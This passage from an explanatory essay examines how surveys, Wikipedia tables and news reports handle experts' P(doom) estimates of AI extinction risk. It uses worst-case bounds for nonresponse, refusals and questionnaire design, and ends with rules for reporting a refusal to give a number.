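She could avoid this by keeping the whole range and calculating the lowest and highest medians it allows, which are 0.25% and 10%. That interval is almost as wide as the worst-case bounds, which are the lowest and highest results possible if the refusers could have given any possible answer.

Finally, she could report the refusals beside the median, as "3% among the 29 who answered, while 14 declined". That way she makes no claim about what the refusers believe. But readers will probably remember the 3% and forget the 14, which has the same effect as leaving them out. She also has to know that the 14 refused and weren't just too busy to answer.

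### How worst-case bounds work

The economist Charles Manski has developed the method since 1989. In Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, he starts from a rule that nobody disputes. Suppose we want to know what share of all invited researchers put the risk at 10% or more. If *r* is the fraction who answered, then

share of everyone = *r* × share among those who answered + (1 − *r*) × share among those who didn't

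The survey reveals everything on the right except the last share, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. Calling the share among those who answered *p*, this gives

*r* × *p* ≤ share of everyone ≤ *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*)

The distance between the two bounds is 1 − *r*, the fraction of people who didn't answer.

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 41% of those asked about the next 100 years put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, but only 15% of the researchers contacted took part. The share of all contacted researchers who would have given such an answer could be anywhere from about 6% (0.15 × 41%), if no nonrespondent would have, to about 91% (6% + 85%), if every nonrespondent would have.

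The bounds are much narrower if we only want to describe the people who took part. Grace and colleagues report that, on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. At that rate, the bounds are 39% and 43%. The survey therefore describes its participants' answers well, but it supports claims about the whole field only if we make an assumption about the people who didn't take part.

A larger survey would not narrow the bounds. If the organisers invited ten times as many researchers and 15% of them answered, the bounds would still be 85 percentage points apart. A larger sample reduces the error that comes from choosing people by chance, but not the share of people who don't answer.

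Some statisticians think such wide bounds are useless. William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, but by 1977 Cochran thought the errors it allowed were too large to be of use. Manski replies that an analyst can always get a single number by assuming more, but that stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible. He calls this the law of decreasing credibility. He recommends starting with the bounds and adding assumptions one at a time, so that everyone can see how much each one narrows them.

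Cochran still has a point, since a range like "between 6% and 91%" is of little use. But the bounds aren't always so wide, and *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* notes that even wide bounds can still allow a comparison of two groups. If the highest possible median of one group is below the lowest possible median of the other, we know which group is more worried without knowing either median exactly.

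### The tournament with refusals added

The bounds on a median come from counting places in a list. Suppose *n* people answer and *k* refuse, and the analyst records every refusal as zero. The list now has *n* + *k* entries, with the *k* zeros at the bottom. The middle of the new list is (*n* + *k*)/2 places up, which is (*n* − *k*)/2 places up the original list. The new median is therefore the old quantile *q*, the value with a fraction *q* of the original answers below it, where

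*q* = (*n* − *k*) / 2*n*, or *k*/*n* = 1 − 2*q*

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a handbook chapter on the method, gives a general formula that agrees with this result. The formula also shows that the method stops working once there are as many refusals as answers, because the median could then be anywhere from zero to 100%. This is why the bounds don't narrow down the median view of all the researchers contacted in 2023.

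For the lower quartile, *q* = 0.25 and *k*/*n* = 0.5, so with *n* = 29, *k* is about 14. The AI experts' lower quartile is 0.25%, so recording 14 refusals as zero would lower their median from 3% to 0.25%, below the superforecasters' 0.38%. If the analyst instead assumed that all 14 refusers thought extinction almost certain, the median would rise to the upper quartile, 12%. The quartiles come from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, but the calculation is new and the refusals are hypothetical.

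| Refusals added to the 29 answers | Refusers as a share of the group | Median if all refusers are at zero | Median if all refusers are near 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| 3 | 9% | about 1.8% | about 4% |
| 7 | 19% | about 0.9% | about 6% |
| 12 | 29% | about 0.36% | about 10% |
| 14 | 33% | 0.25% | 12% |

The figures marked "about" are estimates because they depend on answers between the published quartiles. They are based on the assumption that these answers are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, where going from 0.5% to 1% is the same size step as going from 1% to 2%. On that assumption, the AI experts' median falls below the superforecasters' once 12 refusers are counted as zero. If the answers are evenly spaced on an ordinary scale instead, it takes 14 refusers.

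A few refusals make much less difference. If three experts refused and all thought the risk was zero, the experts' median would still be nearly five times the superforecasters'. The mean would be more sensitive to refusals, since three refusers who thought extinction was certain could raise it by up to nine percentage points but would raise the median by only about one.

Superforecasters can also decline to answer, so it would be unfair to count refusals as zero in one group and ignore them in the other. If a third of each group refused, the AI experts would still have the higher median whether every refusal counted as zero or as a very high number. If refusals counted as zero, the AI experts' median would be 0.25%, and the superforecasters' would fall to their lower quartile, which is too close to zero to read off the published graph. If refusals counted as very high numbers, the medians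 would be 12% for the AI experts and 1% for the superforecasters.

Worst-case bounds are stricter, because they allow the refusing experts to be unworried while the refusing superforecasters are very worried. If a third of each group refused, the AI experts' median could be anywhere from 0.25% to 12%, and the superforecasters' from near zero to 1%. These ranges overlap, so we couldn't be sure which group was more worried. By the table's estimates, the ranges start to overlap when slightly more than a fifth of each group refuses. If fewer refuse, the AI experts have the higher median whatever the refusers believe.

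Superforecasters probably refuse less often than experts, because people who object to putting numbers on uncertain events are unlikely to become superforecasters. The experts' median is therefore less certain than the superforecasters' median.

Data in Hadshar's post can be used to test what happens when an analyst leaves out people who didn't respond. After the tournament, the organisers sent participants another survey, and some didn't reply. The post gives the original extinction forecasts of the 21 AI experts and 78 superforecasters who did.

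| Median forecast of AI extinction by 2100 | Everyone who gave one | Only those who answered the later survey |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.225% |

An analyst who had only the second column would have underestimated the experts' median by a third and the superforecasters' by about two-fifths. In both groups, the people who didn't reply had given higher forecasts than the rest. But the ratio between the groups changed little, from about eight to about nine, because both medians fell by similar proportions. This shows that leaving people out can noticeably distort each group's median while barely affecting the comparison. It can't show whether refusers would give higher or lower forecasts, because only eight experts were missing and all of them had originally been willing to give a number.

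### What the refusers might believe

The researchers who have publicly refused to give a number range from Hassabis, who takes the risk seriously, to Dreyfus, who dismisses it, so no single number would fit them all. But they are too few and too unusual for us to estimate from them what proportion of all refusers are worried.

The AI experts' median would fall below the superforecasters' 0.38% only if at least 13 of the 14 hypothetical refusers thought the risk was lower than that. If ten thought it was near zero and four thought it was above 12%, the experts' median would be about 1%. If twelve thought it was near zero and two thought it was above 12%, the median would be about 0.5%. It is possible that 13 refusers think the risk is below 0.38%, since "probably non-negligible" could mean 0.2%, but this is a much stronger claim than that refusers tend to be sceptical.

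Experts' reasons for not answering can narrow the bounds. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this idea to a study of HIV in Malawi. Some people's test results were missing because of careless data collection, and others' because they had moved away during the survey. If neither reason is related to whether a person has HIV, the analyst can treat those results as missing at random and apply worst-case bounds only to the other missing results.

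Suppose seven of the 14 experts said they had no time and the other seven said that no number could be justified. If the analyst leaves out the first seven and applies worst-case bounds to the others, the experts' median is between about 0.9% and 6%, instead of between 0.25% and 12%. The narrower range is entirely above 0.38%. This approach assumes that being busy is unrelated to P(doom), which is debatable, because experts who expect AI to cause extinction might be more likely to make time to answer.

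An analyst could also make a rough guess at a refuser's missing answer from her answers to other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological risks, and an expert who won't put a number on AI might put one on nuclear war. Refusers' backgrounds could help as well. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If experts with such ties are both more worried and more willing to forecast, leaving out the refusers makes the experts' median too high. An analyst who knew which refusers had these ties could correct for some of this, though she would have to assume that refusers resemble other experts with the same background.

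### When "50%" means "no idea"

All these calculations treat a number as a sincere probability and a blank as a refusal, but people who have no probability in mind often give a number anyway. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that many survey respondents who answer "50%" mean that they have no idea, much as people call something "fifty-fifty" without trying to work out the odds.

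On most questions, an answer of 50% from somebody with no opinion distorts the results only a little, because it isn't far from many sensible answers. In a survey about AI extinction, it puts that person among the most worried people in the sample. A form that forces refusers to type a number could therefore raise the median, while an analyst who records their refusals as zero would lower it, even though their beliefs are the same in both cases.

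*Capturing Richer Information* (2020) describes an experiment in which people could mark a range on a scale instead of a single point. They marked wider ranges when they were less sure, and narrower ranges for a temperature estimate if the question named a particular month. Nobody circled the entire scale in questions about common words. For words the researchers had invented, most people circled all of it, but some marked only the centre point. If the form had accepted only single points, nobody could have distinguished those centre marks from a considered, moderate opinion.

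Ranges are also common when people think about serious risks to themselves. Pamela Giustinelli, Manski and Francesca Molinari asked older Americans about their chance of developing dementia, then asked whether each answer was exact, rounded or a stand-in for a range. Nearly half the respondents had a range in mind. Most people know something about dementia from relatives or friends, and researchers can count how many people develop it. It would be surprising if AI researchers had more precise beliefs about human extinction than these respondents had about dementia.

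Forecasters with the same range of probabilities in mind may still report different numbers if one gives the average and another the median. Scoring rules reward them for reporting the average, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the median might be closer to what we ordinarily mean by a belief. For someone who thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% equally plausible, the average is about 3.4%, more than thirty times the median of 0.1%.

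### A questionnaire that accepts refusals

A better questionnaire would let people state their beliefs in whatever form they hold them, and would still collect useful information from those who won't give a number. It could have four questions.

1. How likely is it that AI will reduce the world's population below 5,000 by 2100? Give one number, or the lowest and highest numbers you consider reasonable, as percentages or as odds such as "1 in 500". If you prefer not to give a number, tick this box.
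2. If you ticked the box, what was your main reason? (The question is unclear; no number could be justified; people would misread the number; the topic distracts from more important ones; I have no time; another reason.)
3. Is this outcome more or less likely than nuclear war reducing the population below 5,000 by 2100?
4. Is it more or less likely than nuclear war killing over a tenth of humanity within five years, at some time before 2100?

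Everyone should answer the last two questions, including people who gave a number. Their numbers would show which probabilities people usually have in mind when they make each comparison. If most people who place AI extinction between the two nuclear outcomes also give it a probability between 0.1% and 3%, an analyst has some reason to assume that refusers who place it there have similar beliefs.

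There are two comparisons because "Is it more likely than nuclear war?" can have opposite answers for mass death and for extinction. In Hadshar's figures, superforecasters considered nuclear weapons more likely than AI to kill over a tenth of humanity (4% versus 2.13%), but AI more likely to cause extinction (0.38% versus 0.074%). When LeCun says that doom from AI is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust, it therefore matters which outcome he means.

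Some refusers will object to the comparisons as well. But, as Keynes held, people can sometimes rank two possibilities without being able to put a number on either, and a few such rankings can be enough when the result is a median. In the example of the 14 refusers, an analyst can show that the experts' median is above 0.38% by finding just two refusers who put the risk higher than that.

The example of odds in the first question could affect the answers. In the survey of the public, people gave far lower estimates after seeing examples of rare events, but they also switched from percentages to odds, so either change could have been responsible. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested separating the two effects by giving one group percentages with examples of rare events and another group odds with examples of common ones. Organisers could try this on a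 small sample before settling on the wording.

The organisers could also vary the payment, offering $50 to a random half of the invited experts and $200 to the other half. The two halves should have the same beliefs on average, even if different proportions of them answer. The true share of experts who put the risk above 1%, for example, must therefore lie within the worst-case bounds from both halves. Manski gives the example of patients of three doctors. If the patients' chance of survival is the same with each doctor, and the separate bounds are 40% to 70%, 20% to 60% and 50% to 100%, that chance must be between 50% and 60%. The bounds might narrow less in a survey, but random assignment would justify the assumption that the two halves have the same beliefs on average.

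A critic might object that experts who could have given a thoughtful estimate of the probability of extinction would tick a refusal box because it is easier. The survey would lose their estimates, and people would mistake a lack of effort for a principled objection.

Some experts may refuse to give a number just to avoid thinking, so the questionnaire should make refusing take about as long as answering. Refusers should have to choose a reason and answer both comparisons, and they should get the same payment as everyone else. Some people will still refuse to avoid thinking, but without that option they would give a hurried number, which the analyst couldn't distinguish from a careful one.

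The organisers can measure what the box costs by giving it to a random half of the experts and requiring a number from the other half. Suppose everyone in the second half answers, and 40% of them put the risk at 10% or more. In the half with the box, suppose that 80% give a number, and that 45% of those put the risk at 10% or more. That is 0.8 × 45% = 36% of the whole half. The remaining four percentage points must come from the 20% of people who would have used the box if they had been offered it, so

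4% / 20% = 20%

One in five of these reluctant people would have given 10% or more when forced to answer, compared with 45% of the willing ones. This calculation assumes that offering the box doesn't change the answers of people who would give a number with or without it. It can't show whether the reluctant people believed the numbers they typed, but their reasons and comparisons from the other half of the experiment would help with that.

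## How should journalists and list-makers report a refusal?

A questionnaire can include a box for experts who won't give a number, but most people learn what experts think from headlines and lists, which rarely include refusals. Wikipedia's article on P(doom) has a table of 39 people, including computer scientists, company founders, journalists and a political live streamer. Every row has a percentage, some with an explanatory footnote.

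### How a remark becomes a percentage

Wikipedia's entry for LeCun is "<0.01%", with the footnote "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". The cited source is an April 2024 TechRadar article by Wayne Williams, *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*. Williams gives the figure and the comparison without quoting LeCun or dating the estimate, and refers readers to an online list for other people's estimates. This may be the *List of p(doom) values* published by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. That list has the same asteroid comparison beside LeCun's name. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy had linked to it a month before the article, in a post giving the same 99.999999% that Williams reports for him. So Wikipedia's figure for LeCun may have come from another list through the TechRadar article, and it isn't clear that LeCun ever gave a percentage.

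A commenter on the LessWrong post *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* asked whether LeCun was on record as putting the risk even below 0.1%. The commenter took him to mean that the danger is very low today and looks manageable, so people can go ahead for now and reconsider if things get worse. Someone with that view could have a P(doom) of 1%.

The comparison doesn't lead to 0.01% either. An asteroid that could wipe us out would probably have to be about ten kilometres wide, like the one that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. On a common rough estimate, one that size hits the Earth every 100 million years, or every million centuries, so the chance per century is

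1 / 1,000,000 = 0.0001%

That is a hundred times lower than the figure in the table. The true chance for the coming century is lower still, because astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids of that size and none is on course to hit us. But LeCun may have meant a smaller asteroid. One about a kilometre wide, which could ruin harvests worldwide without killing everyone, hits roughly every 500,000 years. That is a 0.02% chance per century, twice the figure in the table. The two readings differ 200-fold, and both assume that he meant the next hundred years. Over the next billion years, about ten of the larger asteroids should hit, so "less likely than an asteroid" would be compatible with almost any probability of extinction.

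LeCun has since told Scribner that any guess at P(doom) is a wild one. Readers of the table would not suspect that he thinks this, because his entry is the most exact-looking low number in it.

Booch's comparison with all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner appears as "c. 0%". A small room of 30 cubic metres holds about 1.6 × 10²⁶ oxygen molecules. If the corner takes up a tenth of the room, each molecule has a one in ten chance of being there at a given moment, and the chance that all of them are is

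0.1^(1.6 × 10²⁶)

Written out, this probability is a decimal point followed by more than a hundred million billion billion zeros. Rounding it to "about 0%" is fair, but nobody can be as sure of anything about AI as the exact figure implies. If Booch really held this probability, evidence that made extinction a trillion times likelier would remove only 12 of the zeros, so no disaster could change his mind. The figure was surely his exaggerated way of saying that extinction won't happen, and someone who says that might, if pressed, settle on one in a thousand or one in a billion.

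Hassabis is listed at ">0%". The editors cite his early 2024 *Hard Fork* interview, in which he called it nonsense to attach a probability, and add the footnote "Worth researching really carefully". They include his concern but omit his refusal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is also listed at ">0%", so readers can't tell that Hassabis objected to the question.

People who come closer to answering can also be misreported. Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, is listed at "c. 5–50%" with a date in May 2025, which is when an editor looked up the source, a written interview from 2011. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes what Legg wrote about the first year after something like human-level AI: "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is listed at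 10–90% because he wrote in 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. He was describing which views he found overconfident, and only for a scenario in which very powerful AI arrives soon.

Editors have removed some of the mistakes from the table. A copy from August 2025 gave the Turing Award winner Richard Sutton a P(doom) of 0% because he does not consider human extinction necessarily bad, but someone can hold that view and still think extinction is certain. The table also had Bengio at 50%, which was his figure for the chance of human-level AI within a decade and only one input to his estimate. It now has him at 20%, the estimate he gave in the same 2023 interview. A copy from March 2026 listed one man at −60% to −50%, apparently because he had posted that his P(doom) was "negative 50%".

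### Who is missing

Narayanan, Kapoor, Michael I. Jordan and Jerry Kaplan aren't in the table, and no entry is marked "declined". Gary Marcus is missing too, although he has given a figure, so absence doesn't prove that a person refused. Lower down, the article mentions that academics have called P(doom) unhelpful, but readers don't learn which experts won't give a number.

The people in the table are much more worried than AI researchers in general. A third of them (13 of 39) give a probability of 50% or more. The median entry is 20%, taking the middle of each range, treating ">10%" as 10%, and leaving out Altman and Hassabis. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which is cited in the introduction to the same Wikipedia article, the median answer was 5% for the next hundred years. The outcomes and deadlines differ, but that is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap. Wikipedia's editors add people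 whose numbers have made the news rather than taking a sample, and high numbers are more newsworthy.

Adding the refusers would correct the impression that every serious expert has a number and that they disagree only about how big it is. It would not necessarily lower the median, since some of the refusers are worried.

After giving LeCun's supposed 0.01%, TechRadar told readers that "no one else is even close to being so optimistic", even though Booch had already made his remark about the oxygen and seven participants in the 2022 tournament had put the chance of extinction at exactly zero. Even critics of P(doom) can leave the sceptics out. Shendruk, who calls the figure "a hunch with a percent sign", printed a table with the mocking heading "Everyone who's anyone has a p(doom)". Four of the five people in it are at 10% or more even at the low end of their range, and the fifth, Altman,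 is at ">0%". The table includes neither LeCun nor Hassabis.

*P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected estimates from podcasts about AI safety. When a reader objected that the range excluded many people, the writer, bardoonii, agreed that these podcasts mostly invite guests who already take the danger seriously. LeCun and others who reject the question rarely appear, and when they do, they argue with the premise instead of giving a number.

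An uncertain guest's views may also never reach the public. In January 2025, Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Wikipedia's table lists at ">95%", but nobody released it. Gowers thinks this was probably because he took the risk much less seriously than Yudkowsky did and had only beginners' arguments to offer, though the sound was also poor.

### How the numbers sounded in September 2026

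Hubinger's post included a probability, a deadline and the words "I personally think". Few headlines included all three. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026), a Fox Business story, kept the decade deadline but left out that this was a personal view. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), omits the deadline and combines "10% chance" with "could", which taken literally means a more than 10% chance that AI becomes *able* to kill everyone.

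Other journalists left out the odds. The summary of *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) says people in the industry are warning that AI "could exterminate humanity within the decade", which might mean by 2030 or by 2036. Scribner opened by reporting that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance", a much weaker claim than Hubinger's. The subtitle of the newsletter post *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* (Winnerman, 2026) says the builders of AI "already calculated the odds", although Hubinger had only stated a belief.

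Axios attributed the alarm to a difference in how people understand the number. Within AI laboratories, a P(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent, but people outside them compare it with the risks they accept from planes, drugs and nuclear reactors. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing didn't know how to make it safe.

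The public had a point, since few passengers would feel better if Boeing's head of safety explained that "one in ten" only meant deep uncertainty. But a safety chief's figure would rest on test flights and engineering records, and people who hear Hubinger's figure in the same way will wrongly assume that he has similar evidence.

People inside a community can get used to numbers that would shock anyone else. Lina Khan called herself an optimist at 15% in 2023, and in a table with a median of 20% she would be on the optimistic side. PauseAI places her estimate just below the risk of one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, which is one in six. The comparison gives readers a sense of scale, but it puts a personal guess beside a probability that anyone can work out from the number of chambers in the gun.

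### Should reporters publish the numbers at all?

One argument for publishing numerical estimates is that words convey probability poorly. The former CIA analyst Richards Heuer described an exercise in which 23 NATO officers read phrases such as "probably" and "little chance" and assigned widely different percentages to the same phrase.

Numbers also make it easier to hold people to account. Harford recalls that Tetlock found many expert forecasters too vague to be proved wrong. Harford's example is a pundit who says the economy of Ruritania "may soon be facing a currency crisis" and will never have to admit a mistake. A journalist can ask Hubinger in 2030 whether he still believes his forecast and, if not, what changed his mind.

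Leaving out numbers doesn't necessarily prevent alarm. Coxon gave no percentage, and his post had well over a hundred million views. One critic told Fortune (2026) that the post's generalities would only raise public fear and lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, complained in the same article that Coxon had revealed no specific wrongdoing.

Opponents of publishing say that a percentage makes a guess look more authoritative than it is. When a well-known expert gives a P(doom), Shendruk writes, the number rests on the expert's reputation and not on data. Gold contrasts it with epidemiologists' forecasts during the Covid pandemic, which could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology. Publishing a number may also harm readers. According to Fortune (2026), LeCun said in May 2026 that a small proportion of high school students were depressed because they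 had read that AI would cause human extinction. He offered no figures, and a story without a percentage could frighten them just as much.

Even a correct number can be the wrong thing to discuss. Harford describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never seriously asked whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a reader who knows only that Hubinger says 10% doesn't know what he expects to go wrong or what might prevent it.

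These are good reasons to explain a number, but they don't justify suppressing one that a senior researcher has chosen to announce. It is news that the head of alignment science at a leading AI company believes this, whether or not he is right. A reporter can add that the number is his personal judgement and isn't based on data or an agreed method. The objections are much stronger against numbers attributed to people who never gave them, because those people haven't even put their reputations behind the figures.

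### Rules for a reporter

Journalists and list-makers should begin with the speaker's own words and the date of the remark, not the date someone looked it up. They should then give the outcome, the deadline and any condition, or state that the speaker left them out. Wikipedia's editors do this well for Irving, noting that his 50% applies if someone creates superintelligence and reflects his personal uncertainty. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) left both qualifications out of its headline about his essay, though the text below mentioned that he wasn't claiming precision.

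When an expert compares the risk to something else, such as an asteroid strike, journalists and list-makers should report the comparison and not convert it to a number. If readers need a figure, the report should show the calculation and say who made it, for example "below 0.0001% per century, by our estimate, if he meant an asteroid ten kilometres wide". Journalists and list-makers should also include people who decline to give a number, with their reasons, since someone who thinks the number has no basis is making a different point from someone who fears causing a panic.

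Some entries in a list that followed these rules might look like this.

| Person | What the person said | Outcome and deadline | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | "I personally think it is >10%" | AI kills all humans within a decade | Above 10%, personal judgement |
| Legg, 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | 5% to 50%, doubts that anyone has a good estimate |
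| LeCun, 2026 | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Doom, no deadline | Comparison only |
| Hassabis, 2025 | A number would imply precision "that is not there" | Doom, no deadline | Declined, but calls the risk "definitely non-zero" |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024 | Estimates "lack justification" | Extinction, various deadlines | Declined, no sound method |

A list that sorts experts by their estimates of extinction risk has no right place for Hassabis, who won't give one. Putting him at the bottom, next to LeCun, would make him look unworried, so refusals need their own group. Headlines can mislead in the same way. "DeepMind chief dismisses odds of AI extinction" would be accurate about the odds, but would give most readers the wrong idea of what he thinks about the danger. "DeepMind chief won't put a number on AI extinction, but says the risk is real" avoids this with a few more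 words.
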